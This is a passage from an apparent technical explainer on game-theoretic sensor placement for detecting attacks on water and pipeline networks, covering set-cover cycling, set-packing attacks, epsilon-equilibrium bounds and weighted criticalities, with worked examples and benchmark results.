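To compute a best response, the defender assigns each target a weight and finds the placement that covers the greatest total weight. In the monitoring model, a target's weight is its criticality times its probability of attack. Xu proves that, for any fixed collection of possible placements, an efficient algorithm for this task exists if and only if one exists for solving all the zero-sum security games with those placements.

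One half of the proof shows how to use best responses to compute equilibria. The attacker's linear program has few variables but one constraint for every placement. An algorithm can solve such a program without listing the constraints if it has a subroutine that checks a proposed solution and returns a constraint the solution violates. Computing the defender's best response does this, because a solution that violates any constraint also violates the one for the best-response placement. Column generation, a practical method that adds placements to the program a few at a time, uses the same subroutine.

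Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the defender can cover each target e with at least a given probability x_e, where every x_e is above zero. Xu constructs a game in which the defender earns 1/x_e for stopping an attack on e and nothing for missing it. If she can achieve these probabilities, she can earn at least 1 on average whatever the attacker does. If she can't, every strategy leaves some target on which she earns less than 1 on average. The analyst can therefore answer the question by computing the value of the game. By a classic result in optimisation, any efficient method of answering such questions can be converted into an efficient method of finding the best placement.

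This makes it possible to judge how hard a security game is from the defender's task alone. Xu goes through several applications:

| What the defender allocates | Her best response | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport, one target each | Pick the targets with the largest weights | Easy |
| Officers who can each reach only certain targets | Match officers to targets | Easy |
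| Patrol boats escorting ferries | Route boats through places and times | Easy |
| Air marshals, each covering several flights | Choose overlapping groups of targets | NP-hard |
| Teams of airport screening equipment | Fit passengers into limited capacity | NP-hard |

Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The monitoring model has the same form as the air marshals' problem, because each sensor covers a group of components and the groups may overlap. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if every group contains at most two targets, such as an outbound flight and its return, but it is NP-hard with groups of three.

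Xu's theorem is about all the games with a given set of placements, and a particular game may be much easier. Suppose the targets are the links of a network in which every pair of nodes is connected, and a guard at a node protects all the links that meet there. If all links are equally valuable, choosing nodes uniformly at random is optimal by symmetry. With ten nodes and three guards, this leaves each link unprotected 47% of the time. But finding the defender's best response to an arbitrary attack on this kind of network is NP-hard.

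NP-hardness concerns the worst case, but software can often solve realistic instances exactly. *Additive Security Games* (Clanin and Bhattacharya, 2022) mentions ASPEN, a program for problems like air marshal scheduling, which discards groups of solutions that cannot be optimal. An analyst can also settle for approximate best responses, though this weakens the guarantee.

### When marginal probabilities are enough

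The games in the easy rows often allow a more direct shortcut. If each guard protects one target and can go anywhere, the defender can ignore placements at first and choose only the marginal probability x_e with which she covers each target e. Her program becomes:

- choose probabilities x_e and a number z so as to minimise z, subject to (1 − x_e)w_e ≤ z for every target e, with the x_e adding up to at most b1.

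For 200 targets this has 201 variables, however many guards there are.

Consider a defender who has two guards for four targets with criticalities 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Her best marginal probabilities of guarding them are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which leave an expected loss of 0.2 wherever the attacker strikes. To turn these probabilities into daily assignments, she can cover the first and second targets on 40% of days, the first and third on 40%, and the second and fourth on 20%. Clanin and Bhattacharya explain that a theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann guarantees such a schedule, and that a computer can find it in polynomial time.

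In 2010 Korzhyk and colleagues proved that the defender can efficiently turn marginals into schedules if her guards are interchangeable and each covers at most two targets, or if the guards differ but each covers only one. In all other cases the problem is NP-hard, even if the game is zero-sum. When guards cover more than two targets each, methods based on marginals can return probabilities that no mixture of placements achieves.

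Overlapping monitoring sets cause this kind of error even in small networks. For example, two separate copies of the three-component network have six locations and six components of criticality 1. If the defender has three sensors, an analyst might set the marginal probability of every location to 1/2, which uses all three. Each component is within range of two locations, and 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so the defender wrongly appears to watch every component all the time.

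In fact she can't, because she needs two sensors to watch each copy of the network completely, or four in total. With three, she leaves at least one of the six components unwatched, so an attacker who chooses uniformly gets through at least one time in six. She can limit his chance to 1/6 by randomly choosing which copy gets two sensors and which gets one, then placing them at random within each copy. Every location then has a sensor half the time, as the analyst planned. The mistake was to add the two halves together, because both sensors sometimes watch the same component.

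## How do set covers and set packings give an approximate equilibrium?

A defender can avoid counting the same protection twice by assigning each component to one location. Dahan and colleagues build the defender's strategy this way for components of equal criticality, and Milošević and colleagues later extended the method to components of unequal criticality. A matching strategy for the attacker limits how much better any other defence could do. Neither strategy requires listing every possible placement.

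### Cycling the sensors over a set cover

A set cover is a set of sensor locations that together monitor every component. The smallest set cover has n\* locations. A defender with n\* sensors could monitor every component, so suppose she has fewer.

She arranges the n\* locations of a smallest cover in a circle. Her first placement fills b1 consecutive locations starting at v1, her second fills b1 consecutive locations starting at v2, and so on round the circle. This makes n\* placements, and each day she draws one of them with equal probability. With three locations and two sensors, the placements are:

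| Placement | v1 | v2 | v3 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | sensor | sensor | – | 1/3 |
| Second | – | sensor | sensor | 1/3 |
| Third | sensor | – | sensor | 1/3 |

Each location appears in two of the three placements, so it has a sensor two days in three. In general, each location appears in b1 of the n\* placements, so its marginal probability of having a sensor is b1/n\*. The defender needs only 100 of the about 17 trillion ways to put ten sensors at 100 locations.

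"Cycling" describes how she draws up the list, but she still has to pick from it at random. If her crews moved one step round the circle every day, anyone who had seen yesterday's placement would know today's.

Every component is within range of at least one location in the cover, so the defender watches it with probability at least b1/n\*. Other locations in the cover may watch it too, but this bound doesn't depend on them. If there are several attacks, the expected number she detects is the sum of the probabilities that she watches each attacked component, even when one sensor detects two attacks at once. Her detection rate, the expected share of attacks she detects, is therefore at least b1/n\* whatever the attacker does.

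In the two copies of the three-component network, the smallest cover has four locations, so cycling three sensors through them guarantees a detection rate of 3/4. This is below the best achievable rate of 5/6, but cycling does achieve it, whereas the analyst cannot achieve the rate of 1 she calculated by adding up the marginals.

McCann and Dahan use the same idea when some sensors are more accurate than others. Each sensor takes a turn at each location, so no location always has the least accurate one. If the monitoring sets do not overlap and there are few attacks, this rotation is an exact equilibrium strategy. In other networks, they use it as a heuristic.

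### Spreading the attacks over a set packing

A set packing is a set of components in which no sensor can watch more than one. The attacker takes the largest set packing, which has m\* components, arranges them in a circle, and cycles his b2 attacks over them, so he hits each component with probability b2/m\*.

Each sensor watches at most one of these components, wherever the defender puts it. Her b1 sensors therefore watch at most b1 components, and the expected number of attacks they detect is at most b1 × b2/m\*, a share of b1/m\*. If she has more sensors than the packing has components, b1/m\* exceeds 1 and the only limit is the total number of attacks. The formula b1/max{b1, m\*} covers both cases.

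The attacker must have no more attacks than the packing has components. Otherwise he would have to put some attacks elsewhere, perhaps where one sensor could catch two of them. Dahan and colleagues state their main results for b2 below m\* and show in an appendix that they also hold when b2 equals m\*. The three-component network needs this extension because any two of its components share a sensor location, so its largest packing is a single component, and there is also a single attack.

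### From two detection rates to epsilon

With equal criticalities of 1, the defender's loss L is the expected number of undetected attacks. The two strategies give these bounds:

- defender's worst-case loss: at most b2(1 − b1/n\*)
- attacker's guaranteed gain: at least b2(1 − b1/max{b1, m\*})

Subtracting the second from the first gives the certified gap,

ε = b1b2(1/max{b1, m\*} − 1/n\*).

The pair of strategies is therefore an epsilon-Nash equilibrium with this ε, which also limits the defender's shortfall.

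The factor b2 is there because ε counts attacks. To compare networks, Dahan and colleagues also use a relative measure, the share of the best possible detection rate that the defender might be giving up. The best rate is at most b1/max{b1, m\*} and she gets at least b1/n\*, so this loss of detection is at most

1 − max{b1, m\*}/n\*.

The number of attacks no longer matters. If the defender has at most m\* sensors, the number of sensors does not matter either, only the sizes of the packing and the cover.

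The worked example is a pipeline network with 23 nodes, for which n\* = 4 and m\* = 3. The utility has three detectors and the attacker can make two attacks. Each of the utility's four placements leaves out one location of the cover, so each of these locations has a detector three-quarters of the time. On average, the utility misses at most a quarter of the attacks, or half an attack out of two. The attacker picks one of the three pairs of components in the packing, each with probability 1/3.

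Three detectors can monitor all three components of the packing, so the attacker's strategy guarantees him nothing. The gap is 3 × 2 × (1/3 − 1/4) = 1/2, and the loss of detection is at most 25%.

The true loss must be smaller than 25%. It would reach 25% only if some other defence detected every attack, but three detectors always leave at least one component unwatched, and an attacker who picks his targets at random from the whole network will sometimes hit it. The two bounds do not show how much smaller the loss is. For a network this small, an analyst could find out by solving the linear programs, because there are only 1,771 ways to place three detectors at 23 nodes.

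### Why the packing is never larger than the cover

The formula requires that m\* never exceed n\*, since ε might otherwise be negative. This holds because each component of the packing must be monitored from some location in the cover, and no two of them can be monitored from the same location. The cover therefore has at least as many locations as the packing has components.

Linear programming explains more, including when the two sizes are equal. Give each location v a number x_v, equal to 1 if it belongs to the cover and 0 if not. Give each component e a number y_e in the same way for the packing. The two problems are then:

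- Cover: minimise the total of the x_v, subject to the x_v of the locations that watch any given component adding up to at least 1.
- Packing: maximise the total of the y_e, subject to the y_e in any given monitoring set adding up to at most 1.

If the variables can take fractional values, the two problems are duals of each other, as *Linear Programming Complementation* (2019) sets out for this whole family of problems. The packing total cannot exceed the cover total because the sum of x_v y_e, taken over every location v and every component e that it watches, lies between them. Grouped by component, this sum is at least the total of the y_e, because the x_v multiplying each y_e add up to at least 1. Grouped by location, it is at most the total of the x_v, because the y_e multiplying each x_v add up to at most 1.

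By the duality theorem, the best fractional cover and the best fractional packing have the same total, which we can call f. Allowing fractions can only shrink the smallest cover and enlarge the largest packing, so

m\* ≤ f ≤ n\*.

When the covering and packing problems both have optimal fractional solutions that are whole numbers, m\*, f and n\* are equal. Aharoni, Erdős and Linial call this situation "particularly satisfying" in *Optima of Dual Integer Linear Programs*, partly because polynomial-time algorithms then exist for finding the solutions. In this case ε is zero, so the pair of strategies is an exact equilibrium, and the defender can tell this from the sizes of the cover and the packing alone.

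With one sensor and one attack, the defender's best guaranteed detection rate is exactly 1/f, according to a theorem that *Fractional and Circular Separation Dimension of Graphs* (2016) takes from the literature on fractional graph theory. To achieve this rate, she divides each x_v in the best fractional cover by f and uses the results as probabilities. Conversely, if she has a mixed strategy that lets her watch every component with probability at least α, dividing its probabilities by α gives a fractional cover of total size 1/α. *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games* (2023) uses this step to prove a duality theorem.

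A defender with several sensors cannot rely on this shortcut. No defence can detect more than a share b1/f, but she may be unable to reach that share because two of her sensors may watch the same component. With three sensors on the two copies of the three-component network, f = 3 and b1/f = 1, but the best possible detection rate is 5/6. A cover made of whole locations gives a weaker guarantee, but she can always achieve it.

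### How far the gap overstates the error

In the three-component network, any two locations form a smallest cover and any single component is a largest packing. With one sensor and one attack, the defender splits her time equally between v1 and v2, while the attacker always targets the same component. Her worst-case loss is 1/2 and his guaranteed gain is 0, so the certified gap is 1/2. The value of the game is 1/3, so her worst-case loss is only 1/6 above it. The remaining 1/3 comes from the attacker's strategy, which gains nothing if the defender knows it.

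However, the bound of 1/2 on regret is tight. If the attacker always hits e1 or e3, the defender's regret is 1/2, as it was when the ε = 1/2 algorithm produced such a pair. If he always hits e2, the attacker's regret is 1/2, because the defender catches him every time and he could get through half the time by switching.

Other small networks show how the gap and the shortfall can vary. A ring of k has k locations and k components, and each sensor watches two neighbouring components. The three-component network is a ring of three. The complete network is the earlier one with ten nodes, whose components are the links between them. The last row of the table has seven components and seven locations. Each sensor watches three components, and every pair of components has exactly one location in common. With one sensor and one attack, the results are:

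| Network | n\* | f | m\* | Certified gap | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| Ring of 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring of 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.167 | 0.067 |
| Ring of 21 | 11 | 10.5 | 10 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| Complete network, 10 nodes | 9 | 5 | 5 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| Seven components, every pair shares a location | 3 | 2.33 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.095 |

In the rings, the cover and the packing differ in size by at most one. This difference matters a lot when the sizes are 2 and 1, but very little when they are 11 and 10.

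In the complete network, the defender's strategy accounts for the whole gap. Her cover leaves out one node, so she watches the links to that node only 1/9 of the time. If she chose all ten nodes equally often, she would watch every link 1/5 of the time. The shortfall is larger with three sensors, where cycling through the cover guarantees a detection rate of 33%, while choosing three nodes uniformly at random gives 53%.

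In the seven-component network, the defender's strategy detects at least 1/3 of attacks, which is fairly good because the best possible rate is 3/7. The gap is still large, at 2/3, because any two components share a sensor location, so the attacker's packing can contain only one component.

### Results on 13 water networks

Dahan and colleagues tested their method on 13 benchmark water networks, and the results were much better than in the last two rows of the table. In six of the networks, n\* and m\* were equal, so the cover and packing strategies formed an exact equilibrium. In the other seven, the certified loss of detection was between 1.7% and 6.7%.

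They give 2.7% as the average, although the 13 figures they list average about 2.2%. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion. Even in the worst of the 13 networks, if the best possible defence detected 80% of attacks, cycling would detect at least about 75%. The true losses may be smaller, because these figures are proven upper bounds.

The rings suggest one reason for such good results. A cover of 15 and a packing of 14 would give a loss of 6.7%, and in a large network the two sizes can differ by several and still be close in proportion. The result may not carry over to other infrastructure, because sensors with ranges that overlap as heavily as in the complete network could produce much larger gaps.

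An analyst finds n\* and m\* by solving two integer programs, which are linear programs whose variables must be whole numbers. The cover program has one variable for each location, and the packing program has one for each component. A network with 1,000 locations therefore needs only 1,000 variables for the cover, however many sensors the defender has. Both problems are NP-hard, so the software might be unable to solve them for some networks, but Dahan and colleagues report that the approach scaled to large benchmark networks. They then refine the cover strategy with column generation.

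### When the analyst cannot find the smallest cover

The proofs of the two bounds never use the fact that the cover is the smallest or the packing the largest. Suppose an analyst has a cover with n′ locations and a packing with m′ components, found by any method. The defender can cycle over the cover to detect at least a share b1/n′ of attacks, and the packing shows that no defence can guarantee more than b1/max{b1, m′}. The certified gap becomes

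b1b2(1/max{b1, m′} − 1/n′),

as long as b1 is no larger than n′ and b2 is no larger than m′. This gap is at least as large as the original one, because n′ cannot be below n\* and m′ cannot be above m\*.

The usual quick way to find a cover is a greedy algorithm that repeatedly picks the location that covers the most components not yet covered. For a packing, the analyst can go through the components one at a time and keep each one that shares no sensor location with those already chosen.

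The greedy algorithm can return a cover that is larger than necessary. For example, say a sensor at v1 watches e1, e2 and e3, one at v2 watches e4, e5 and e6, and one at v3 watches e2, e3, e4 and e5. The algorithm picks v3 first, because it watches the most components, and then needs both v1 and v2 to cover e1 and e6. With one sensor, cycling over these three locations guarantees a detection rate of 1/3. The components e1 and e6 form a packing, so no defence can guarantee more than 1/2. Since v1 and v2 already cover everything, the analyst can drop v3. Cycling over the remaining two locations guarantees 1/2, which matches the upper bound and gives an exact equilibrium.

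If the largest monitoring set has d components, the greedy algorithm's cover is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d times as large as the smallest possible cover. When d = 10, this factor is about 2.9, so in the worst case the defender's guaranteed detection rate could fall to about a third of what the smallest cover would give.

In practice the packing usually gives a tighter bound than this general limit. If an analyst finds a cover of 22 locations and a packing of 18 components for a defender with five sensors, the defender detects at least 22.7% of attacks and could not have guaranteed more than 27.8%. She therefore loses at most 18% of the best detection rate she could have guaranteed, and the analyst can establish this without computing n\* or m\*.

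### How many detectors does a utility need?

Dahan and colleagues designed the construction to find how many detectors a utility should buy. The utility sets a target detection rate α, say 75%, and wants the fewest detectors that can meet it against the worst possible attack. This is a bilevel problem because the utility chooses the number of detectors and an inspection strategy, and the attacker solves his own optimisation problem in response. Dahan and colleagues show that the equilibria of the zero-sum game solve this problem.

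The two bounds on the detection rate turn directly into bounds on the number of detectors. Cycling reaches the target if b1/n\* is at least α, so αn\* detectors, rounded up, are enough. The attacker's strategy holds the rate to b1/m\* or less, so the utility needs at least αm\* detectors, rounded up. For the pipeline network with n\* = 4 and m\* = 3, this gives:

| Target detection rate | Detectors that are enough | Detectors the packing shows are necessary |
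|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 3 | 3 |
| 90% | 4 | 3 |

For the first three targets, the utility knows exactly how many detectors to buy. For the 75% target it needs three, even though the certified loss of detection with three detectors is as high as 25%. Rounding helps because the utility can only buy whole detectors. For the 90% target, the bounds don't show whether three detectors are enough.

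The two answers differ by at most α(n\* − m\*), rounded up. If the cover is only one larger than the packing, the utility will buy at most one detector too many, however large the network is. In a small network, one extra detector can still be a costly mistake. In the three-component network, the bounds for a target of 2/3 are one and two detectors. One is enough, but only if the defender also uses the third location.

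### Why the number of attacks drops out

Neither of these bounds depends on b2, which helps because the utility probably doesn't know how many places an attacker could hit at once. Cycling monitors every component with probability at least b1/n\*. The share of attacks detected is an average of such probabilities, so it is also at least b1/n\*, however many attacks there are.

The best possible detection rate does not depend on b2 either, as long as b2 is below m\*, so the defender in Dahan and colleagues' model can plan as if there were a single attack. The argument is easiest to follow with one sensor. Let r be the best detection rate the defender can guarantee against a single attack, and suppose the attacker uses his equilibrium strategy for that game. He cannot hit any component with probability greater than r, because the defender could then detect more than r by keeping her sensor where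 it watches that component. The packing also implies that r is at most 1/m\*, so he hits each component with probability at most 1/m\*.

If the attacker has b2 attacks instead of one, he can multiply all these probabilities by b2. None of the results exceeds 1, because b2 is at most m\*, so he can randomize over attack plans that hit each component with its new probability. Wherever the sensor is, the expected number of attacks it detects is also multiplied by b2. It was at most r, so the defender still detects at most a share r of the attacks. She can guarantee that share with the strategy that was best against a single attack, since it watches every component with probability at least r.

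Once the attacker has more than m\* attacks, the defender's best strategy can change completely. One of McCann and Dahan's examples has five monitoring sets that do not overlap, containing 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1 components. The defender has four sensors and the attacker has ten attacks, twice the number of components in the largest packing. If the sensors are perfect, cycling them over the five locations detects 80% of the attacks and misses two on average. Leaving the sensors permanently at the four largest sets is better, because the defender can then lose only the single component in the fifth set. Against an attacker with only one attack, though, the permanent placement is worse, because he would hit the unwatched component and succeed every time, whereas cycling would stop him four times out of five.

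## What happens to the error when some targets matter more than others?

Cycling gives every location in the cover an equal share of the sensors. This makes sense when all components have a criticality of 1, but a water utility would rather protect its main pumping station than a hydrant in a side street. If it cycles its sensors, the certified gap can be large even when the cover and the packing are the same size.

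### Exact weights when monitoring sets do not overlap

Milošević and colleagues solve the game exactly for one attack and monitoring sets that do not overlap. Only the most critical component in each set matters, because a sensor that watches it watches the rest of the set too. Number the locations so that these highest criticalities run in descending order from w_1 to w_n, and let S_j be the sum 1/w_1 + … + 1/w_j. The defender uses only the first p locations, where p is the largest j for which

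(j − b1)/S_j ≤ w_j.

The value of the game is V = (p − b1)/S_p, and the equilibrium strategies are:

- The defender puts a sensor at location j with probability 1 − V/w_j if j is at most p, and never otherwise.
- The attacker hits the most critical component in set j with probability 1/(w_j S_p) if j is at most p, and never otherwise.

Suppose there are two components, of criticality 1 and 0.2, each with its own location, and the defender has one sensor. Then S_2 = 1/1 + 1/0.2 = 6. Since (2 − 1)/6 is less than 0.2, she uses both locations, and the value of the game is 1/6. She places the sensor at the critical component's location with probability 5/6 and at the minor one's with probability 1/6. An attack on the critical component succeeds with probability 1/6 and causes a loss of 1, while an attack on the minor one succeeds with probability 5/6 and causes a loss of 0.2, so her expected loss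 is 1/6 in both cases.

To do as much damage as possible, the attacker has to make the two components equally worth guarding. A successful attack on the minor component does a fifth of the damage, so he attacks it five times as often and attacks the critical one only one time in six. If he attacked both equally often, the defender would keep her sensor at the critical component, and his average gain would be only 0.1.

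The proof for the general case bounds the expected loss from above and below. If the attacker hits the most critical component in any of the first p sets, the probability that it is unwatched is V/w_j, so the expected loss is V. For the lower bound, each component he might hit adds 1/S_p to the expected loss when it is unwatched. The defender's b1 sensors can watch at most b1 of these p components, so the attacker gains at least (p − b1)/S_p, which equals V. The formula also gives the probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in the earlier example with two guards and four targets.

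With three components of criticality 1 and one of 0.2, again with a location each, the defender may ignore the minor component altogether:

| Sensors | Value of the game | Sensor at each critical component | Sensor at the minor component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 1/3 | never |
| 2 | 0.333 | 2/3 | never |
| 3 | 0.125 | 7/8 | 3/8 |

With one sensor, an attacker gains 0.2 for certain by hitting the unwatched minor component but can expect 0.667 from any of the others, so any day the sensor spent at the minor component would be wasted. With three sensors, the critical components are so well protected that the minor one becomes worth attacking, and the defender has to watch it some of the time. Milošević and colleagues prove that extra sensors never reduce the number of locations the defender uses.

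When all components are equally critical, by contrast, Dahan and colleagues prove that the defender watches every component with positive probability in every equilibrium, provided that she has fewer than n\* sensors and the attacker has fewer than m\* attacks.

Part of this also holds for networks with overlapping monitoring sets. An equilibrium defence can leave component e unwatched with probability at most V/w_e, because otherwise the attacker could gain more than V by hitting it. If w_e is no greater than V, this limit is at least 1, so the defender may leave e unwatched all the time.

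### The error as a sum of two terms

There is no equally simple formula for several sensors with overlapping monitoring sets, so Milošević and colleagues return to covers and packings. The defender cycles her sensors over a smallest cover, and the attacker picks a component from a largest packing, each with equal probability. Let w_max and w_min be the highest and lowest criticalities in the network. The defender leaves no component unwatched with a probability above 1 − b1/n\*, and no successful attack costs her more than w_max. The attacker gains at least w_min whenever his target is unwatched. The bounds are therefore:

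- defender's worst-case loss: at most w_max(1 − b1/n\*)
- attacker's guaranteed gain: at least w_min(1 − b1/max{b1, m\*})

Writing w_max as w_min + (w_max − w_min) splits the certified gap into two terms:

ε = b1 w_min(1/max{b1, m\*} − 1/n\*) + (w_max − w_min)(n\* − b1)/n\*.

The first term is the error for equal criticalities and one attack, multiplied by w_min, so it is zero when the cover and the packing are the same size. The second term is the spread of criticalities multiplied by the share of the cover that has no sensor on a given day. It stays above zero until the defender has n\* sensors, unless all components are equally critical.

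In the two-component example, n\* and m\* are both 2, so the first term is zero. The second is 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.4. The defender's cover is optimal and consists of the same two locations she uses in equilibrium, but she mistakenly uses them equally often. An attacker who always hits the critical component causes an average loss of 0.5, three times the 1/6 she could have guaranteed. If she changes her probabilities from 1/2 and 1/2 to 5/6 and 1/6, she removes the whole error without buying anything.

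The regrets would understate this mistake, as they can in the three-component network. When both sides choose between the two components with equal probability, each side's regret is only 0.2, but the defender's shortfall is 0.333.

### More sensors or better weights?

If the second term is larger, the defender should first reconsider how she divides her sensors between critical and minor components, since this costs nothing. If the first term is larger, changing this division will probably not help much. She may need more sensors, or may need to place some outside the cover, as in the three-component network.

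More sensors always help in the sense that matters most to her. Each one lowers the bound on her worst-case loss by w_max/n\*, until it reaches zero at n\* sensors. The second term shrinks steadily too, but the first term grows until she has m\* sensors and only then falls. Take the earlier pipeline network, with n\* = 4 and m\* = 3, and suppose that its criticalities range from 0.9 to 1 and that there is one attack:

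| Sensors | First term | Second term | Certified gap | Worst-case loss, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.225 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third sensors each lower the limit on the manager's losses by 0.25. The gap still grows because the lower bound, which comes from the attacker's strategy, falls even faster. A manager who looked only at the gap might wrongly conclude that these two sensors were a waste of money.

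The division into two terms is also partly a matter of convention. The same gap can be written with w_max in the first term:

ε = b1 w_max(1/max{b1, m\*} − 1/n\*) + (w_max − w_min)(1 − b1/max{b1, m\*}).

The two versions agree when n\* = m\*, but otherwise their terms can differ greatly. Suppose we add a fourth component to the three-component network, with a criticality of 0.01 and a location of its own. Now n\* = 3 and m\* = 2. With one sensor, Milošević and colleagues' version gives a first term of about 0.002 and a second of 0.66, which suggests that almost nothing is wrong with the coverage. The other version gives 0.167 and 0.495. If the defender ignores the new component, which she can safely do, she is back in the original network, where cycling has a certified gap of 0.5 that comes entirely from the difference between the cover and the packing. Adding one unimportant component hides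 this problem in Milošević and colleagues' version because the first term is multiplied by w_min. Comparing n\* and m\* directly is therefore safer than relying on a small first term.

### Concentrating on the most critical group

Milošević and colleagues give a condition under which the defender can ignore everything except the most critical components. Call the components of criticality w_max the critical group, and let w′ be the highest criticality outside it. Let n′ be the size of the smallest set of locations that covers the group, and m′ the size of the largest packing within it. The defender cycles her sensors over this smaller cover, and the attacker spreads his attack over this packing. The condition is

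w_max − w′ ≥ w_max b1/n′.

This is easier to interpret when rearranged as w′ ≤ w_max(1 − b1/n′). The right-hand side is the limit on her loss from an attack on the critical group. The condition therefore means that the attacker can't do better by hitting something she never watches. When it holds, her worst-case loss is at most w_max(1 − b1/n′), and the certified gap is

ε = b1 w_max(1/max{b1, m′} − 1/n′).

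The second term has disappeared. The limit on her losses can't be higher than before, because covering part of a network never takes more locations than covering all of it. If n′ = m′, the strategies form an exact equilibrium.

In the network with three components of criticality 1 and one of 0.2, a defender with one sensor meets the condition easily, since 0.8 is more than 1/3. Concentrating on the critical group gives her the exact equilibrium from the earlier table:

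| | Cycle over all four locations | Cycle over the three critical locations |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's worst-case loss | 0.75 | 0.667 |
| Lower bound on the attacker's gain | 0.15 | 0.667 |
| Certified gap | 0.60 | 0 |

The gap falls by 0.6, but the defender's worst-case loss falls by only 0.083. The other 0.517 comes from a better attack strategy, so her original defence was already fairly good. The analyst could have learned some of this without changing either strategy. The lower bound of 0.15 is calculated as if every unwatched component were worth 0.2, although three of the four are worth 1. An attacker who chooses among all four components with equal probability gains at least 0.55, which reduces the gap to 0.2. This calculation is worth doing before spending money to reduce a gap.

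The condition fails in the two-component example, where a single sensor covers the whole critical group. If the defender leaves it there, the attacker hits the minor component and she loses 0.2 every time. This is slightly more than the 1/6 she could guarantee, but much less than the 0.5 she risks by cycling. So concentration can still improve on cycling when the condition fails, as long as the analyst counts the loss from unwatched components.

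### Weighted covers and packings

Real networks rarely divide into one critical group and everything else. *Strategic Monitoring of Networked Systems with Heterogeneous Security Levels* (Milošević, Dahan and colleagues, 2023) develops a more general method that chooses which components to ignore and weights the remaining locations at the same time. Each component has a security level from 0 to 1, which measures the effort an attacker needs to compromise it. A sensor raises this level to 1, and the defender tries to maximize the lowest expected level in the network. A security level of 0.2 is mathematically equivalent to a criticality of 0.8, so we can keep using criticalities.

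The first step is to find what they call a generalised covering set. Let w_v be the criticality of the most critical component that a sensor at v can watch. The analyst solves this program:

- choose a set of locations, a probability x_v between 0 and 1 for each of them, and a number z so as to minimise z, subject to (1 − x_v)w_v ≤ z for every chosen location v, w_e ≤ z for every component e that no chosen location can watch, and the x_v adding up to b1.

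An ordinary set cover must cover every component, but this one may leave out any component whose criticality is at most z. For each location, the program has one yes-or-no variable and one probability, however many sensors the defender has. It counts a component's protection only once, even if the component is within range of several chosen locations.

The second step turns the probabilities into actual placements. Milošević and colleagues use an algorithm by Dziubiński and Roy that splits off one placement at a time. If the defender uses n locations, the algorithm produces n + 1 placements to draw from.

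In the third step, the analyst looks for a good attack to see how much better any defence could be. Let T be a packing of |T| components, with |T| greater than b1, and let S_T be the sum of 1/w_e over those components. An attacker who hits each component with probability 1/(w_e S_T) is sure to gain at least (|T| − b1)/S_T. The analyst picks the packing that maximises this guarantee. Milošević and colleagues call this a nonlinear set packing problem, because the quantity to maximise is a ratio. The largest packing is not always the best. In the network with three critical components and one minor one, attacking all four guarantees the attacker 3/8, while attacking only the three critical ones guarantees him 2/3.

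When the monitoring sets do not overlap, the two bounds are equal and the method gives an exact equilibrium. When all criticalities are equal, the method reduces to cycling over a smallest cover and spreading the attack over a largest packing.

### Better bounds and better defences

The method improves the bounds, but it does not always improve the defence. Milošević and colleagues illustrate their model with a network of three locations and seven components. In terms of criticality, it looks like this:

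| Location | Components that only this location can watch | Components it shares with a neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.8 (with v2) |
| v2 | 0.5 | 0.8 (with v1) and 0.8 (with v3) |
| v3 | 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.8 (with v2) |

With two sensors, the program gives each location a probability of 2/3 and bounds the loss at 0.267. The actual worst case is 0.167, because two of the three locations always have a sensor, so every shared component is watched. The three components of criticality 0.5 form a packing that guarantees the attacker 0.167, so the defender's strategy is optimal.

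With one sensor, the lowest limit the program can reach is 0.5, which requires the defender to leave out one of the three locations. She then never watches one of the components of criticality 0.5, so her worst-case loss is also 0.5. The older method, which cycles over all three locations, has a higher limit of 0.533, but its actual worst-case loss is 0.333. This is the best possible, because the same packing guarantees the attacker 0.333.

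An analyst should therefore calculate the actual worst-case loss of each defence and keep the defence with the smaller loss. For each component, she adds up the probabilities of the placements that miss it and multiplies the total by the component's criticality. The largest result is that defence's worst-case loss.

### Tests on a water network

Milošević and colleagues tested the weighted method on ky5, an anonymised model of a real water network in Kentucky with 52 miles of pipe. It has 420 possible sensor locations and 496 pipes that an attacker could contaminate. With 19 sensors, the defender could watch every pipe. With fewer, the bounds guaranteed that her result was within 4.7% of the best possible on average, and the true difference averaged 3.6%.

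This is a large improvement on the two-term formula. The criticalities in this test were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so with ten sensors the second term alone would be 0.6 × 9/19, or about 0.28. However, the percentages are relative to the lowest expected security level, which is 1 minus the worst-case loss, so they look small for the same reason that errors measured in detected attacks do. If the best possible level is 0.9, a level 3.6% lower means a worst-case loss of about 0.13 instead of 0.1.

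The criticalities were also assigned to the pipes at random. In a real town, the most critical pipes might be close together, for example around a hospital. A few sensors might then cover all of them, or the monitoring sets might overlap so much that the bounds would be further apart. We can't tell from the test which is more likely.

The study compared the method with two standard algorithms, column generation and multiplicative weights. Milošević and colleagues had already used column generation in 2019 to improve the cover strategy. Multiplicative weights builds a defence from a long series of best responses to a changing attack. On ky5, column generation found exact solutions quickly when there were few sensors, but its running time grew exponentially with their number. Column generation was still about 100 times faster than multiplicative weights, which needed 2,480 rounds to guarantee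 an error of at most 0.1. The packing bound took less than 0.2 seconds to compute.

The defences also differed in how easy they would be to carry out. The weighted method never used more than 20 locations, while the other two algorithms used up to 180. A utility that sends crews out with portable detectors might reasonably accept a result 3.6% below the best possible to get a schedule with so few stops.

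### Tests on a power grid

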